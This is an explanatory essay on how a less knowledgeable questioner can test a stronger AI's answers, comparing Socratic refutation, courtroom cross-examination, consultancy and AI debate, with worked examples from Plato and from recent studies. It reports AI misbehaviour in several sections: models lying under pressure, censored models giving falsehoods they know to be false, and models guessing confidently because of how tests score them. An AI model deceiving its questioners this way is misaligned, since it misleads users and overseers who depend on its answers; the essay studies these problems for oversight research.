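# Socratic questioning of a stronger AI by a weaker questioner, compared with cross-examination and debate

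## What problem is a weaker questioner trying to solve?

AI systems now answer questions that the people asking cannot answer themselves and often cannot check, but those people still have to decide what to believe. They can nearly always ask another question, though it is much less clear how much this helps them decide. Researchers in AI safety have worked on this problem over the past decade. Questioning an AI in this position resembles both Socratic questioning and cross-examination. Socrates, an Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BC, examined people's claims by asking them questions and reasoning only from their answers. In cross-examination, a lawyer questions the other side's witness in court.

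*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In one case, written by clinicians, a 36-year-old with asthma is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times and asks how soon to get care. The case had sixteen versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool chose "see a doctor within 24–48 h" in fifteen of them, although three physicians, working from clinical guidelines, had rated the case as one for the emergency department. With test results added, the tool still chose the slower option in thirteen of sixteen versions. Its explanations described the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that this did not prove immediate respiratory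 failure.

The man is invented, but many people are in his position. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Newer models also make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on 150 respiratory scenarios. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 7 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20.

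The patient could not have worked out the advice himself, and reading the explanation does not settle whether he should follow it. The explanation is fluent and cites the right warning sign, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this point about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in general. But the patient can ask what four failed doses of an inhaler usually mean, which finding would have changed the recommendation, or what happens overnight if the advice is wrong.

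### The oversight problem

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside an older one from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), which concerns how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. The scarce resource is human attention in the older definition and human competence, which is harder to supply, in the newer one.

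Much of this research is aimed at training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs that a judge approves. A judge who approves a convincing error therefore rewards the model for producing it. That mistake could affect every later conversation with the model, whereas the patient's would harm only one person. *Comprehension Audits* also notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so for now the protocols are mostly research proposals.

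A weaker questioner has little trouble with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the standard example from computer science. If an AI reports that some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true, it can supply the assignment, and anyone can substitute the values and check. Medical advice can't be checked this way, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues use it to illustrate the problem. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In the experimental design they recommend, clinicians assess the results at the end, a check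 that a patient relying on the model would not have.

All the methods below have three roles. The questioner asks, the respondent answers, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. One person can hold two roles; the asthma patient, for example, is both questioner and judge. "Weaker" means only that the questioner or judge knows less about the subject than the respondent, or reasons less well about it.

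### How an answer comes to be wrong

An AI can give a wrong answer for at least three reasons. It may have a false belief and report it, it may have no belief on the matter and make something up, or it may believe the right answer but give a different one.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. If they do not agree, the model has "no belief" on the point. This definition is behavioural and leaves open whether a model believes things as people do, but it is enough to distinguish the three cases.

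An honest mistake is a sincere report of a false belief. A model may have learned a popular misconception from its training text, or it may reason badly about a whole class of cases. The asthma advice looks like an honest mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke but made mistakes when the urgency depended on how the illness was developing.

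A confident guess is different, because there is no belief behind it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in the autumn. They compare the model to a student in an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Most of the tests developers use to measure their models score answers this way, so optimising for them encourages guessing.

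In a deliberate misreport, the respondent has the answer but gives a different one. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) study models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, rather than models built for an experiment. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, the Qwen3 models often produce falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the information. "Deliberate" may be too strong a word for a habit instilled by training, but the questioner is in much the same position as with a liar, because the respondent could have given the true answer and did not.

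These differences matter because each of the obvious checks catches one kind of error and misses others. Asking again is a good way to catch a guess. At most one of the three birthdays can be right, and anyone who sees all three knows not to rely on any of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method draws several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers scatter across the groups. They state that it does not help where a model is systematically wrong. A model with a misconception will repeat it every time, and a respondent that lies consistently will repeat the lie. If the asthma patient had asked again, he would very probably have got the same advice and felt reassured.

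Ren and colleagues use a check with the opposite weakness. They compare what a model says under pressure to deceive with its answer to a neutral question. If the two differ, the model has misreported its belief. The check misses honest mistakes, because the model's statement and belief then agree, even though both are false. It also requires a neutral setting, and a questioner who does not know what might give the model a reason to deceive cannot be sure of having found such a setting.

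*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classifies confident errors by another test, which is whether any rewording of the question, with no hints added, produces the correct answer. If one does, the model had the knowledge but misapplied it, like people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If none does, the knowledge is missing or out of reach. Kim and colleagues call this second kind of error a confabulation, a word Farquhar and colleagues had used differently, for answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A weaker questioner cannot apply this test, because without already having the correct answer they can see that two answers disagree but not recognise which, if either, is correct.

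Finding such a disagreement is useful because two incompatible answers cannot both be true. But the questioner still doesn't know which one is false, and has learned little about the cause. Under the marking rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, a contradiction alone does not count as evidence of deception, and misreadings, miscalculations and changes of mind are separate cases.

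### What questions can do

People also use the word "Socratic" for questioning with several different purposes, one of which is teaching. A teacher who leads a pupil to a proof by questions alone already knows the proof and chooses each question to guide the pupil towards it. Teaching of this kind would correct a respondent's honest mistake, but a questioner who knows less than the respondent lacks the knowledge needed to choose the questions.

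Another purpose is to test a claim to knowledge. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates explains his own practice this way. The oracle at Delphi had declared that no one was wiser than he was. This puzzled him, because he did not think himself wise, so he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom to see whether they deserved it. The essay *socratic method* (2009) takes this story as Socrates' own description of what was distinctive in his philosophising. Such a test can discredit the respondent without answering the original question. That result is useful to an overseer but limited, because the patient who finds that the chatbot's answer can't be trusted still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

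Questions can also elicit something that the respondent knows but has not said. A lawyer does this with a reluctant witness, and Casademunt and colleagues try to do it with censored models. This use of questions requires a respondent who knows more than the questioner, which suits the overseer's situation well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues expect that supervising very capable systems will involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". But elicitation works only if the respondent has knowledge it is withholding. A model that is guessing will respond to pressure with more guesses, which the overseer may mistake for admissions. So the overseer needs to be able to both elicit and test, without knowing beforehand which the case calls for.

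### Four ways to arrange the questioning

The elenchus, from the Greek word for refutation or cross-examination, is Socrates' practice of testing a claim by drawing further answers from its holder and showing that they conflict with it. Reich (1998) describes it as probing each response to see whether the person's whole set of beliefs is consistent. The respondent claims to know more, while Socrates usually says that he does not know. Socrates both asks the questions and judges whether the claim has survived, but he may use only what the respondent has accepted. Scholars have long disputed what a conflict proves about the original claim. The method also depends on honest answers, which *The Strangeness of Socrates*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the scholar Gregory Vlastos, lists among the things Socrates must assume.

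Courtroom cross-examination makes no such assumption. The lawyer for one side questions a witness called by the other, and a judge or jury decides the case. The witness ordinarily knows more about the events, but the lawyer may know a good deal about the witness from documents and earlier statements, and so is often less ignorant than Socrates professes to be. Because someone else decides, the lawyer's purpose is to win, and the lawyer does not need to be convinced of anything. The two practices meet in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates, on trial for his life, questions his accuser Meletus in front of the jury.

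Consultancy is an experimental arrangement from AI research in which a judge hears a single, more knowledgeable expert argue for one answer and may question that expert before deciding. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, explains that the expert scores only if the judge picks the assigned answer, and so is plainly biased, but has to seem cooperative in case the judge notices and rules the other way. Open consultancy lets the expert choose which answer to argue for. This is closer to consulting a chatbot, and it avoids what *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls "forced false advocacy", which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

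Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way of supervising AI, adds a second expert. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker, less informed judge, human or machine, tries to work out which answer is correct. In the version that Bowman describes, training rewards each debater according to the judge's final confidence. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gains a little and the debater for B loses a little. The judge in this version may ask questions but does not have to think of all of them, because each debater has a reason to attack weaknesses in the other's case. Bowman compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

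The weaker party has to find the flaw unaided only in the elenchus and in consultancy, which are also the arrangements closest to the asthma patient's. The central question is therefore whether a weaker judge can reliably expose errors by questioning alone, without looking the answer up, running a test, ringing a doctor or inspecting the model's internal workings. "Reliably" is harder to define, because a judge who rejects everything avoids accepting errors but learns nothing. Bowman's standard allows many questions to stay unresolved as long as the judge gets right the ones that do resolve. By that standard, the man with asthma has to notice that the chatbot has not given him good enough grounds for waiting until tomorrow, but he does not have to establish how ill he is.

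## How does a Socratic refutation work, and what does it show?

Socrates wrote nothing, and most of the evidence for how he questioned people comes from the dialogues of his follower Plato. Hugh Benson, in *socratic method*, draws a standard form of refutation from them. The respondent answers an opening question with a claim, p, which should display his wisdom. Socrates asks further questions, and the respondent accepts three more claims, q, r and s. Socrates then shows that q, r and s together entail not-p, so the respondent has accepted four claims that cannot all be true.

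Socrates derives the contradiction from p together with the interlocutor's other answers, so his refutation is only as good as those answers. *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) follows Vlastos in using this point to distinguish the elenchus from a *reductio ad absurdum*, which derives a contradiction from the refuted claim alone.

The form closely fits some of the best-known passages in Plato, but not every conversation. O'Connor, reviewing the 2002 essay collection *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, reports that all twelve essays answer "No", several of them because Socrates argues in too many different ways.

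### Euthyphro's definition of piety

In the *Euthyphro*, a man who considers himself an expert on religion is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a servant who had killed someone, and the servant died before the father heard from his advisers what to do with him. Socrates, who is about to stand trial himself, asks Euthyphro what piety is. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Euthyphro answers that what is dear to the gods is holy and what is not dear to them is unholy ("holy" and "pious" translate the same Greek word). Socrates repeats the second half with "hateful" in place of "not dear", which is a stronger claim, and Euthyphro lets the change pass. This definition is p. Euthyphro then grants four premises, given here with the standard page references to Plato:

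- q: The pious and the impious are exact opposites, so nothing can be both (7a).
- r: The gods quarrel, and there is enmity between them (7b).
- s: The disagreements that make enemies are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad (7c–d). Socrates reaches this by elimination. People who disagree about a number, a size or a weight can calculate, measure or weigh.
- t: Each group of gods loves what it considers right and hates the opposite (7e).

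Together, r, s and t imply that some gods love things other gods hate. Given p, those things are both pious and impious, which q rules out. Socrates applies this result to the lawsuit, saying that Euthyphro may be pleasing Zeus and offending Cronus by punishing his father.

Socrates could refute Euthyphro without a theory of piety. He had to know how people settle an argument about weight and keep track of what Euthyphro had agreed to. Someone who knows much less than the respondent can do both, so the method looks promising for a weaker questioner.

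But Euthyphro could easily have escaped by giving up r. If the gods never quarrel, his definition is consistent with everything else he granted. Socrates was badly placed to object, because he doubted r himself. Earlier in the dialogue, when Euthyphro defended his lawsuit by pointing out that Zeus put his own father in chains, Socrates replied that he found such stories hard to accept, and wondered whether this was why he was on trial. After the refutation, he still adds the condition "if the gods do dispute".

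Euthyphro tries a narrower version of this escape. He says no god disputes that a wrongful killer should be punished. Socrates answers that human litigants don't dispute it either; they argue about who did wrong. He then suggests amending the definition so that the pious is what *all* the gods love. Euthyphro accepts, and since the gods' quarrels no longer refute the definition, Socrates needs a new argument.

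Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first. But a thing is god-loved only because the gods love it. So the gods love a thing because it is pious, and it is god-loved because they love it. Socrates concludes that being pious and being god-loved are different. This argument works even if the gods agree about everything, though Euthyphro could have replied that the gods' love is what makes a thing pious. John Cooper, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), cites this passage as a case in which Socrates declares the definition false. Cooper adds that Socrates does not usually consider whether the additional ideas might be at fault instead.

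Euthyphro complains by this point that his statements won't stay where he puts them. The Greek word for this puzzlement is *aporia*, literally "no way through", and many of the dialogues end in it. David Wolfsdorf, in *Trials of Reason* (2008), describes the best outcome in the early dialogues as well-reasoned belief and the worst as perplexity, and finds no case in which the speakers reach the ethical knowledge they wanted. Cooper thinks that Socrates still sees progress, because the speakers have learned that some answers are wrong and have found a few ideas worth keeping. Not every respondent would agree, and Euthyphro ends the conversation by saying he has an urgent appointment.

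### Saying what one believes

Socrates' one firm rule for respondents is that they must give their real opinion. Davidson's *Plato's Philosopher* collects several of Socrates' protests when they don't. In the *Gorgias*, he tells Callicles not to play games by answering whatever comes into his head. When the sophist Protagoras offers to let a point stand "if you wish", Socrates refuses because he wants to test "you and me", not an "if".

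Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, is surprised by the rule that respondents must say what they believe. Logically, an elenchus shows that a set of propositions is inconsistent, and anyone can do that with propositions that nobody believes. Socrates needs belief because he is also examining the person, and a contradiction among statements that a man accepted only for the sake of argument would reveal nothing about him. Vlastos thought the elenchus was meant to discover both how everyone ought to live and whether this respondent lives that way.

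On Benson's reading, the answerer's belief is also the only qualification a premise needs. When the general Laches defines courage as wise endurance, Socrates asks him whether an unskilled man who dives into a well is braver than a skilled one. Socrates will use the answer only if Laches believes it, but he does not ask whether it is obvious or whether experts agree. Benson thinks this suits a man who questions anyone he meets, because everybody has beliefs but few people have premises that are certain.

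A passage in the *Republic* seems to break the rule that the respondent must believe the premises. Thrasymachus asserts that injustice is a virtue, and when Socrates wonders whether he is serious, Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes. "It makes no difference," Socrates replies. Benson argues that Thrasymachus's assertion was the claim Socrates meant to refute, not a premise. Socrates was about to derive its opposite from other things that Thrasymachus knew he believed. He thought Thrasymachus was already committed to that opposite, but he would not use it as a premise until he had derived it. Benson's precise version of the rule therefore requires the respondent to believe the premise and to recognise that he believes it.

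Socrates cannot enforce the rule that respondents say what they believe. A respondent who sees where the questions are going can avoid contradiction by denying a premise he believes. He can also grant a premise he does not believe, in which case the resulting contradiction is not in his beliefs. Benson suspects that Protagoras does something like the first when he disowns opinions he would be ashamed to admit. Socrates could at least complain to the respondent and appeal to his honour, but that is not much help with a language model that may not be answering sincerely.

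### Which belief is false?

Even if Euthyphro answers with complete honesty, his refutation shows only that at least one of his statements is false. Vlastos made this difficulty famous in a 1983 article and called it "the problem of the elenchus". Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false, but he has proved only that it conflicts with premises he has not argued for. Socrates sometimes notices that there is a choice about which statement to reject. In the *Protagoras*, he finds that the claim that each thing has only one opposite conflicts with the claim that wisdom is distinct from temperance. He asks "which shall we renounce?" and then, as Potter observes, drops the one he disagrees with.

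Vlastos found a solution in the *Gorgias*. There Socrates argues against Polus and then Callicles that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and says outright that he has proved it. He warns Callicles that unless Callicles refutes this conclusion, he will disagree with himself for the rest of his life. Vlastos inferred that Socrates was relying on an unstated principle, which Vlastos labelled A: anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.

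If A is true, Polus cannot protect his false belief for long by giving up whichever premise Socrates used against it. He still has other true beliefs that contradict it, and Socrates can start again from those. Vlastos added a second assumption, B, that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent, and took his long record in argument as the evidence. Together, A and B imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by A he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it, and his beliefs would be inconsistent, contrary to B. So when Socrates shares the premises q, r and s, they are true, and p must be false.

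Other scholars attacked this solution almost at once, and *Socratic Philosophizing* (2012), a survey of the debate, sets out their objections. Richard Kraut thought it would be astonishingly arrogant of Socrates to believe A, because he had a finite stock of arguments and could not be sure of finding a new one whenever a respondent backed out. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argued that Socrates could never have gathered evidence for A, because A is a principle about true beliefs and his method reveals only that a person's beliefs are inconsistent, not which of them are true. They also found a gap in the logic. The true beliefs that A promises need not be moral ones, so Socrates' moral beliefs could all be consistent with each other even if one was false, because the false one might conflict only with some belief of his about ordinary facts.

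Potter's objection is simpler, and I think it does the most damage for anyone who wants to use the method.

Suppose only one of my true beliefs contradicts a false belief of mine. When I discover the conflict, I don't know which belief to give up, and I give up the true one. My beliefs are now consistent, but I am still wrong. To rule this out, A would have to guarantee that people hold some true beliefs they cannot give up, and Potter sees no easy way to establish that. A would also be much harder to defend outside ethics, because someone can be wrong about the dose of a drug without holding any belief that contradicts the mistake.

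In his reply to Kraut the same year, Vlastos conceded that there is no evidence for A in any dialogue except the *Gorgias*. He now thought that in the dialogues he dated earlier, Socrates argues much as other philosophers do. Socrates picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the respondent's thinking, that he sees no serious risk of the respondent retracting them.

### Davidson on consistency and truth

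Davidson took up the problem because it resembled one in his own philosophy. He thought that making our beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge", since some of them are almost certainly false and we don't know which. Yet he believed that Plato, late in his career, regained confidence in the elenchus as a way of reaching truth through consistency. Davidson thought this confidence rested on the assumption that "there is enough truth in everyone" for us to hope to learn what a good life is (quoted in Gjesdal 2014, *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*).

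Davidson had a general argument for an assumption of this kind. Its two parts, according to Bueno's *Davidson and Skepticism*, are that we must take the objects of a belief to be its causes and that beliefs are by their nature mostly true. For example, if a speaker of an unknown language utters a certain word whenever rain starts to fall, we take the word to mean rain. We could not also decide that nearly everything she believes about rain is false, because we would then have no grounds for thinking that her beliefs were about rain. If this is right, a false belief normally has many true ones around it, which a patient questioner can use to expose it.

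Bueno argues that none of this defeats the sceptic. A more specific problem for the elenchus is that if most of a person's beliefs are true, that is as good a reason to trust p as to trust q, r and s. The claim also covers a vast number of beliefs about everyday things such as rain, doors and breakfast, so it is little evidence of how often people are right about piety or medicine.

*Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* defends a bolder position, that Socrates can claim to have proved anything true only if consistency is sufficient for truth. Consistency is sufficient only on a coherence theory, according to which beliefs are true because they fit together. A serious objection to this theory is that two people can each have consistent beliefs and still contradict one another, so a patient choosing between two consistent doctors could not tell from their consistency which of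 them is right.

### Benson on the claim to knowledge

Benson avoids the problem by denying that Socrates was trying to prove p false. His argument starts from the sincerity rule. Socrates requires only that the respondent believe each premise, and the respondent believes p too. Socrates therefore has no reason to treat the premises as more credible than p, so he cannot conclude that p is the false belief. He can conclude only that p, q, r and s are not all true. Benson also assumes that a person who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it. It follows that the respondent lacks the knowledge he claimed, whichever belief is false.

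Benson's reading fits the *Euthyphro* well. Euthyphro claims to be an expert and believes the stories about quarrelling gods, so it doesn't matter that Socrates doubts them. The reading also fits the story of the oracle.

Benson counts 34 interlocutors in Plato's Socratic dialogues, and 21 of them have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise. Only 7 come to accept their ignorance, and Benson marks one of those, the general Nicias, with a "perhaps". Euthyphro and Laches are not among the 7, because they admit only that they cannot put what they know into words. In 12 of the 21 cases Socrates says he hopes to learn something from the respondent, but evidently he never does. The conversation usually stops after an admission of ignorance. The only exceptions Benson finds are Meno and the slave-boy whom Socrates questions about geometry.

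These are counts of scenes that Plato composed, so they don't show how often such questioning works. Because no respondent passes, the dialogues contain no example of Socrates recognising a real expert, and the test might be failing some people who know their subject. Passing would be only weak evidence of knowledge. Potter points out that a false belief can survive a lot of questioning if the arguments against it are weak, and a questioner who knows little about the subject is likely to have weak arguments.

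Benson's assumption about knowledge is also demanding. People know many things about courage or justice without having a consistent theory of either, as the philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966. Benson accepts this and replies that Socrates was interested in a stronger kind of knowledge, closer to complete mastery of a subject. That may be right about Socrates, but it limits how useful Benson's result is to someone who has to act on an answer. A doctor with contradictory beliefs about the lungs fails the Socratic test but may still be right that a patient should go to hospital.

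### How much should a conflict count against the thesis?

Benson's argument works only if the premises are no more credible than the thesis. Kraut thought Socrates chose premises that were more credible than the thesis, and so did Vlastos after his concession.

Suppose a judge considers each of four beliefs, including the thesis p, 90% likely to be true before noticing any conflict between them. Suppose also that the beliefs are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the odds on the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656, which leaves a chance of about 0.344 that at least one is false. The questioner then rules out the case where all four are true by showing that the beliefs conflict. The judge initially gave p a 0.1 chance of being false, and every case in which p is false is among those that remain. The chance that p is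 false therefore rises from 10% to 0.1 ÷ 0.344, or about 29%.

So after a logically flawless refutation, p is still 71% likely to be true. Each of the premises also has a 29% chance of being false. (The four figures add up to more than 100% because more than one belief may be false.)

If p starts at 50% and the other three premises at 95% each, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.429, and the chance that p is false rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.571, or about 87.5%. In general, if p starts with probability *a*, and the other premises are all true with probability *b*, the chance that p is false once the conflict appears is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *ab*). The table applies this formula to other cases, with invented starting figures.

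| Thesis at the start | Premises at the start | Chance that the thesis is false after the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | three at 90% | 29% |
| 50% | three at 95% | 87.5% |
| 50% | ten at 95% | 71% |
| 50% | Euthyphro's four, all at 95% | 84% |
| 50% | Euthyphro's four, with the gods' quarrels at 20% and the rest at 95% | 55% |

The last two rows show how two people might judge the same argument. Someone confident that the gods quarrel should all but give up the definition. Someone who shares Socrates' doubts about the quarrels has hardly any reason to change his mind about the definition, and should mostly attribute the contradiction to the premise that the gods quarrel. The row with ten premises shows that a long chain of questions weakens a refutation even when each premise is quite likely to be true, because each added premise could be the false one.

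Several refutations can show that a claim is probably false when one cannot. In the first case, p and each premise had a 90% chance of being true. If p also conflicts with a second, entirely separate set of three premises, then p can be true only if both sets contain a falsehood, which is less likely than one of them containing one. The chance that p is false rises from 29% to 60%, and a third separate set raises it to 85%. This is perhaps the best case for the view that coherence leads to truth. A false belief among mostly true ones should conflict with several separate sets of them, and each conflict makes it less plausible to blame the premises. Ronald Polansky made a related point against Vlastos when he argued that Socrates never established his central moral doctrines by a single refutation and could not have done so.

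The calculation makes the refutation look stronger than it is, for two reasons. It treats the beliefs as independent, but Euthyphro's ideas about what the gods love and about their quarrels probably come from the same stories, so if the stories are unreliable, both sets of ideas are too. It also leaves out how the questioner found the conflict. Anyone with a thousand beliefs, each 90% likely to be true, can expect about a hundred false ones, and a persistent questioner may well find some that contradict a true thesis.

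The man with asthma from the opening example knows first-hand that he has used his inhaler four times and is still wheezing, so he has better grounds for these premises than for the chatbot's advice. But these facts alone do not contradict the advice to see a doctor within a day or two. He also needs the premise that wheezing after four doses calls for emergency care. If he can get that premise only by asking the chatbot, it comes from the same source as the advice he is testing.

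## Must a questioner know the answer in order to draw it out?

Even after a successful refutation, the man with asthma would still need the right answer. Plato's *Meno* contains the best-known example of someone reaching a right answer by responding to questions. Meno, a young aristocrat, asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is. Socrates replies that what we call learning is recollection, and he offers to demonstrate this with one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. He insists that he will only ask questions, not teach.

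### The slave-boy's lesson

Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, which has an area of four square feet, and asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says twice as long, but four-foot sides give an area of sixteen, not eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know.

Socrates now adds three more squares to the first, making one large square with four-foot sides. He draws a line from corner to corner across each of the four small squares, so that the lines form a tilted square in the middle. Each line cuts a small square in half, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, each with an area of two. Its area is therefore eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

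| What Socrates asks | What the boy answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the side of the doubled square? | Twice as long: four feet | Invites a claim |
| How big is a square with that side? | Sixteen | Tests the claim |
| Must the side be more than two feet and less than four? | Yes; he tries three | Narrows the search |
| How big is a square with a three-foot side? | Nine | Tests the new claim |
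| From what line do we get eight, then? | He does not know | Invites another claim |
| Shall we fill up the empty corner? | Yes | Supplies the drawing |
| Does each of these lines cut a square in half? | Yes | Supplies the diagonal |
| How many halves are inside the lines, and how big is that? | Four; eight | Tests the diagonal |

Someone who didn't know how to double a square could have asked every question in the table that tests a claim, because those questions require only counting. The same person could also have confirmed the answer once the diagonal was drawn. But Socrates could hardly have known to draw the diagonal unless he already had the solution, and the boy doesn't suggest drawing it. In the translation published by Perseids, a digital classics project, Socrates asks how large the tilted square is and the boy says he does not understand. Socrates then tells him, in the form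 of a question, that the lines have cut the squares in half.

Vlastos thought that refutation had done all it could by the time the boy admitted his ignorance. It had shown him that he was wrong, but Vlastos writes, in a passage Angus quotes in *Gregory Vlastos’ Socrates and Nietzsche’s Critique of Metaphysics*, "It does not begin to bring him to the truth he seeks". To get the boy any further, Socrates has to stop acting as an opponent. Angus places this change at the moment when Socrates extends the diagram, and argues that exposing contradictions in wrong answers could never have drawn out the same response.

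Refutation does give the boy some guidance, since each failed guess is either too big or too small. After three feet he could have tried 2.8, which gives an area of 7.84, and then 2.9, which gives 8.41. But the exact length is the square root of eight, about 2.828, and no fraction equals it. He could have corrected his guesses forever, getting closer, without finding the answer or the reason for it.

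The lesson also shows that a "yes" proves little. In *The Maieutic Machine*, an essay about AI systems that question their users, the computer scientist Rossi warns that people may not notice the influence of a question because it seems less directive than a statement. The boy would probably have agreed to a badly chosen line too. The last step protects him from this mistake, because he counts the halves and gets eight.

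### The midwife

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato gives Socrates a different account of his questioning. Socrates says that he practises his mother's trade, midwifery, on minds. He has no wisdom of his own to give birth to, but he can help others deliver their ideas and then test whether the result is alive or a "wind-egg", an infertile egg. The adjective "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, comes from this passage. If the description is accurate, a questioner can draw out knowledge that he does not have.

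Benson (2012), in *Plato’s Socrates in the Theaetetus*, distinguishes Socrates's questioning of Theaetetus from his examination of supposed experts such as Euthyphro. Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, readily admits that he doesn't know what knowledge is, so Socrates has no false claim of expertise to expose. He draws out Theaetetus's beliefs and tests their consequences, hoping to get from admitted ignorance to knowledge. Benson finds the same practice in the second half of the slave-boy's lesson, after the boy has given up.

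The boy arrives at the diagonal within a few minutes. Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception, then true judgement, and finally true judgement with an account, but Socrates rejects all three and they part without a definition. The conversations may end differently because Socrates knew the geometry but did not know what knowledge is. However, defining knowledge is also far harder than doubling a square, and these are only two scenes by one author.

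Socrates says that real midwives are women past childbearing who have had children, because human nature is too weak to master a skill in something it has never experienced. Yet he compares himself to a midwife and describes himself as barren. He claims that many of his companions have made astonishing progress without learning anything from him, but Plato does not show any of those conversations.

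### Trials of Socratic teaching

Modern learners answer Socrates' questions much as Meno's slave did. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, put the fifty questions to educated adults and adolescents. The vast majority gave the same wrong answers as the boy. After the whole dialogue, almost half of the participants could not double a square of a different size.

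Three members of the same research group, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, later turned the dialogue into a classroom lesson, described in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (2017). They worked with 81 teenagers at two sessions of a science camp in Patagonia. One class of 41 had a forty-minute lesson built around 23 of the questions and wrote down an answer to each. The other class of 40 spent the time on a quiet activity. Everyone then had to draw a square with exactly twice the area of a given one. In the taught class, 57% succeeded, and nobody in the other class did. Those who succeeded also solved 63% of a set of related problems in which using the diagonal helps, compared with 17% for the taught pupils who had failed and 11% for the untaught class.

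The 57% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out nine taught pupils who could not answer the last question of the dialogue. Counting them as failures would lower it to a little over 40%. The comparison also shows only that the lesson was better than no lesson. It had no third class in which a teacher simply explained the diagonal, so it can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of seeing the solution. The pupils had answered 97% of the questions, yet many had not understood the argument. Plato seems to have expected something like this, since at the end of the lesson Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only after someone has asked him the same things many times and in many ways.

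Trials of AI tutors come closer to comparing asking with telling. For *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who could not yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation. After each practice attempt, participants saw the correct answer, read a general explanation, read an explanation that also covered their own mistake, or talked to a Socratic tutor built on the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one problem, a yard has 500 feet of fencing and a ten-foot gate that needs none. When one participant left an entire side out of the equation, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it. The participant then wrote the right equation.

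The tutor brought people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On harder versions of the practised problems, its group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two groups that read explanations, enough to move an average learner to about the 59th percentile. The researchers had predicted no benefit. But the result was barely statistically significant, and it did not extend to problems that required other skills. The Socratic sessions also took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice.

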